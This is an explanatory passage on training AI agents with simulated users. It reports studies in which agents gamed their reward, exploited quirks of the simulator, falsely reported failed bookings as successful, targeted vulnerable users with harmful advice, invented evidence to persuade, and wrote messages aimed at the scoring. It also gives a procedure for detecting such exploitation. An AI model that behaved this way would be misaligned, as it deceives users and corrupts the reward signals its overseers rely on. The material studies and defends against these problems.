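Larger simulators trained better assistants only when the simulators were fine-tuned. On WildBench, assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. With role-play 3, the win rate was 61.3% for the original 14-billion-parameter model, 60.0% for a newer model of the same size, and 63.3% for a newer 32-billion-parameter model. None of the differences between the role-play versions was statistically significant.

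A likely reason is that fine-tuning directs a larger model's extra capacity toward predicting real users' messages. The larger fine-tuned simulators predicted these messages more accurately, while a larger prompted model may only write more fluently. But the evidence for a size effect rests mainly on the 32-billion-parameter run, because the difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models could easily be chance.

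A fine-tuned simulator learns from conversations with older assistants. As the new assistant changes, it may steer the conversation into situations that those records don't cover. The simulator's replies can become unrealistic there, and the assistant may learn to exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, although this gives the assistant less practice with questions that help later in the conversation.

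### A user who always answers the same way

Zeng and colleagues found signs of exploitation in customer-service training even though a state check supplied the reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on part of their LOGIGEN data, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user both times. The only difference was the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are:

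P(word) ∝ exp( score / T )

Suppose two possible next words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 1.5^10, or about 58, so the simulator picks the more likely word 98% of the time. A simulated user at this temperature gives almost the same answer whenever the agent asks the same question.

The agent's reward rose faster and higher with the simulator at 0.1 than at 1.0. But when GPT-4.1 played the user in τ²-bench's retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user it stayed high throughout. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

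The faster rise is weak evidence of exploitation, because a predictable user also makes GRPO's comparisons depend less on luck. The later decline is stronger evidence, because extra training made the agent worse with an unfamiliar user, with no sign of this in its training reward.

Zeng and colleagues interpret this as the agent finding phrases that draw hints or favourable replies from the simulator. They don't show which phrases, so the agent may instead have adapted to a narrow but realistic kind of customer. The curves also seem to come from single runs. Still, a temperature near 1 is a sensible default because it takes no extra compute. Zeng and colleagues also recommend using simulators from several model families, varied personas and occasional interruptions.

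The paper's main result calls for similar caution. Its best model scored 79.5% on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user, the same model that simulated the user in training. Many of the competing systems were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user.

### When the user's approval is the reward

An agent rewarded for user approval can increase its reward by misleading the user. Suppose a booking tool fails in 20% of conversations. Customers give a thumbs up 90% of the time when they believe they have a booking and 10% of the time when they hear that it failed. An honest agent's approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. An agent that always reports success gets 90%, because customers can't see the tool's error message and believe they have a booking.

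In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The agent learned to respond to a failed booking by claiming success or talking the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement.

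The agent could also target particular users. In one experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice. The agent learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Averaging over all users would mostly hide this behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change.

Attempts to prevent harmful behavior had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying but began discouraging people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding general safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the data.

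The 2024 experiment used conversations of only one or two turns and involved no real users. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many real users resemble them.

Later experiments found related problems even when the simulated users weren't built to reward harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Qwen, on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Human participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so its improvement at selling carried over to real people. Its rate of misrepresenting products also rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%. The trained Qwen model also misrepresented products more often, though its sales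 to simulated customers hardly improved.

The effect was much larger when the reward was a change of belief. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which used records of historical London trials, the agent played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another model played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict. The reward was mainly the rise in that probability over three turns.

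Training with a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Over 100 training steps, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By then, almost every trial with a stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% for an agent trained with a neutral juror. Simulated users who are harder to persuade may therefore make an agent less honest if honest arguments rarely succeed with them.

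The habit of making false claims carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which weren't part of the training. Some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies, because agents from later in training were also worse at recognising invented evidence when asked directly. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between honesty and persuasion by combining instructions on acceptable arguments, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading arguments.

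### What a state check leaves open

When a required booking fails, a state check gives no reward for falsely reporting success, because the database contains no booking. But an agent that honestly reports the failure also gets zero, so the check removes the incentive to lie without rewarding honesty. When the rules forbid the booking, an honest refusal and an invented confirmation both leave the database unchanged, so both earn full reward.

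Lying can raise an agent's score when the customer's decision affects the database. Suppose the customer, Yusuf, would accept either a white or an unlit keyboard, but the answer key contains only the unlit one. An agent that falsely says the white one is sold out will succeed more often than an agent that offers both.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) showed that an objective reward can encourage deception. They trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over groceries, with a reward based only on the price. A seller with a minimum of $1 who sold for $1.60 would gain $0.60, whether or not the buyer was happy. The trained model negotiated better but was less honest about its price limit. Training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains. All the bargaining partners were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well these tactics would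 work on people.

A shop can catch more misleading statements by comparing what the agent says with its tool results. A program can check simple claims such as "your exchange is complete", and a judge can check claims about stock levels, prices and the shop's rules. A false statement should lower the reward more than an honest failure does. The penalty should also cover omissions, since an agent can mislead Yusuf by never mentioning the white keyboard.

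### Testing for simulator exploitation

The following procedure starts with the cheapest tests:

1. Before training, set aside at least two simulated users from model families that won't play the user in training. Use one to test the agent every 50 or 100 steps. If the training reward rises while this score falls, return to an earlier version of the agent. Save the other user for the final test, because choosing a version by its score makes that score look better than it should.
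2. Train one agent with each candidate simulator and test every agent with every user, including the untrained agent. Keep the scenarios and rewards the same, and repeat the training if possible. *MIMESIS*, for example, used nine unfamiliar users.
3. Read conversations from early, middle and late in training, using the same 50 scenarios and hiding which version produced them. Count any habit that becomes more common. Changes without a "yes", hurried conversations and vague requests for the customer to fix things are good places to start. Look also for messages aimed at the scoring. In *OdysSim* (2026), a model in training began to state that its relationship score should be perfect, until a detector and a penalty cut such messages from 20–25% to almost none.
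4. Test suspicious messages directly. Stop the conversation before the message, replace it with a neutral one that asks for the same thing, and continue both versions many times. If the original wording helps only with the training user, the agent has probably learned a quirk of that simulator.
5. Have people talk to the untrained agent and the best trained one without knowing which is which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success, the test needs about 380 conversations per agent, or roughly $4,000 to $4,900 in total at the rates Dou and colleagues paid. Check some of these conversations for false statements, since people may approve of an agent that has misled them.

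In this invented example, a builder trains one agent for a shop with simulator A and another with simulator B, and saves simulator C for the final test. Each figure is a success rate over about 400 conversations.

| Agent | User A | User B | User C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 42% | 45% | 41% |
| Trained with A | 78% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Trained with B | 66% | 64% | 62% | 55% |

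The builder should compare agents within a column. Comparing across columns mainly shows which users are easier. For example, the untrained agent scores 50% with A and 42% with B.

The highest number in the table belongs to the agent trained with A, but its improvement nearly disappears with everyone else. The share of its gain that carries over to C is

( 47 − 45 ) / ( 78 − 50 ) = 7%

For the agent trained with B, the ratio is (62 − 45)/(64 − 42), or 77%. With 400 conversations per figure, a difference between two agents has a margin of error of about seven points. The first agent's two-point gain with C could therefore be chance, but the second agent's 17-point gain is almost certainly real, which is consistent with the human results.

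The table doesn't show what went wrong with A, but the transcripts might. Suppose A's agent often asks, "What else does your request include?", and A lists every fallback in its instructions. If B, C and people usually answer "nothing", the agent has found a quirk of A. If A instead gives complete answers to ordinary questions, the agent has probably learned to expect unusually helpful customers. The builder could fix the first problem by rewriting A's disclosure rules, and the second by adding users who answer only what the agent asks.
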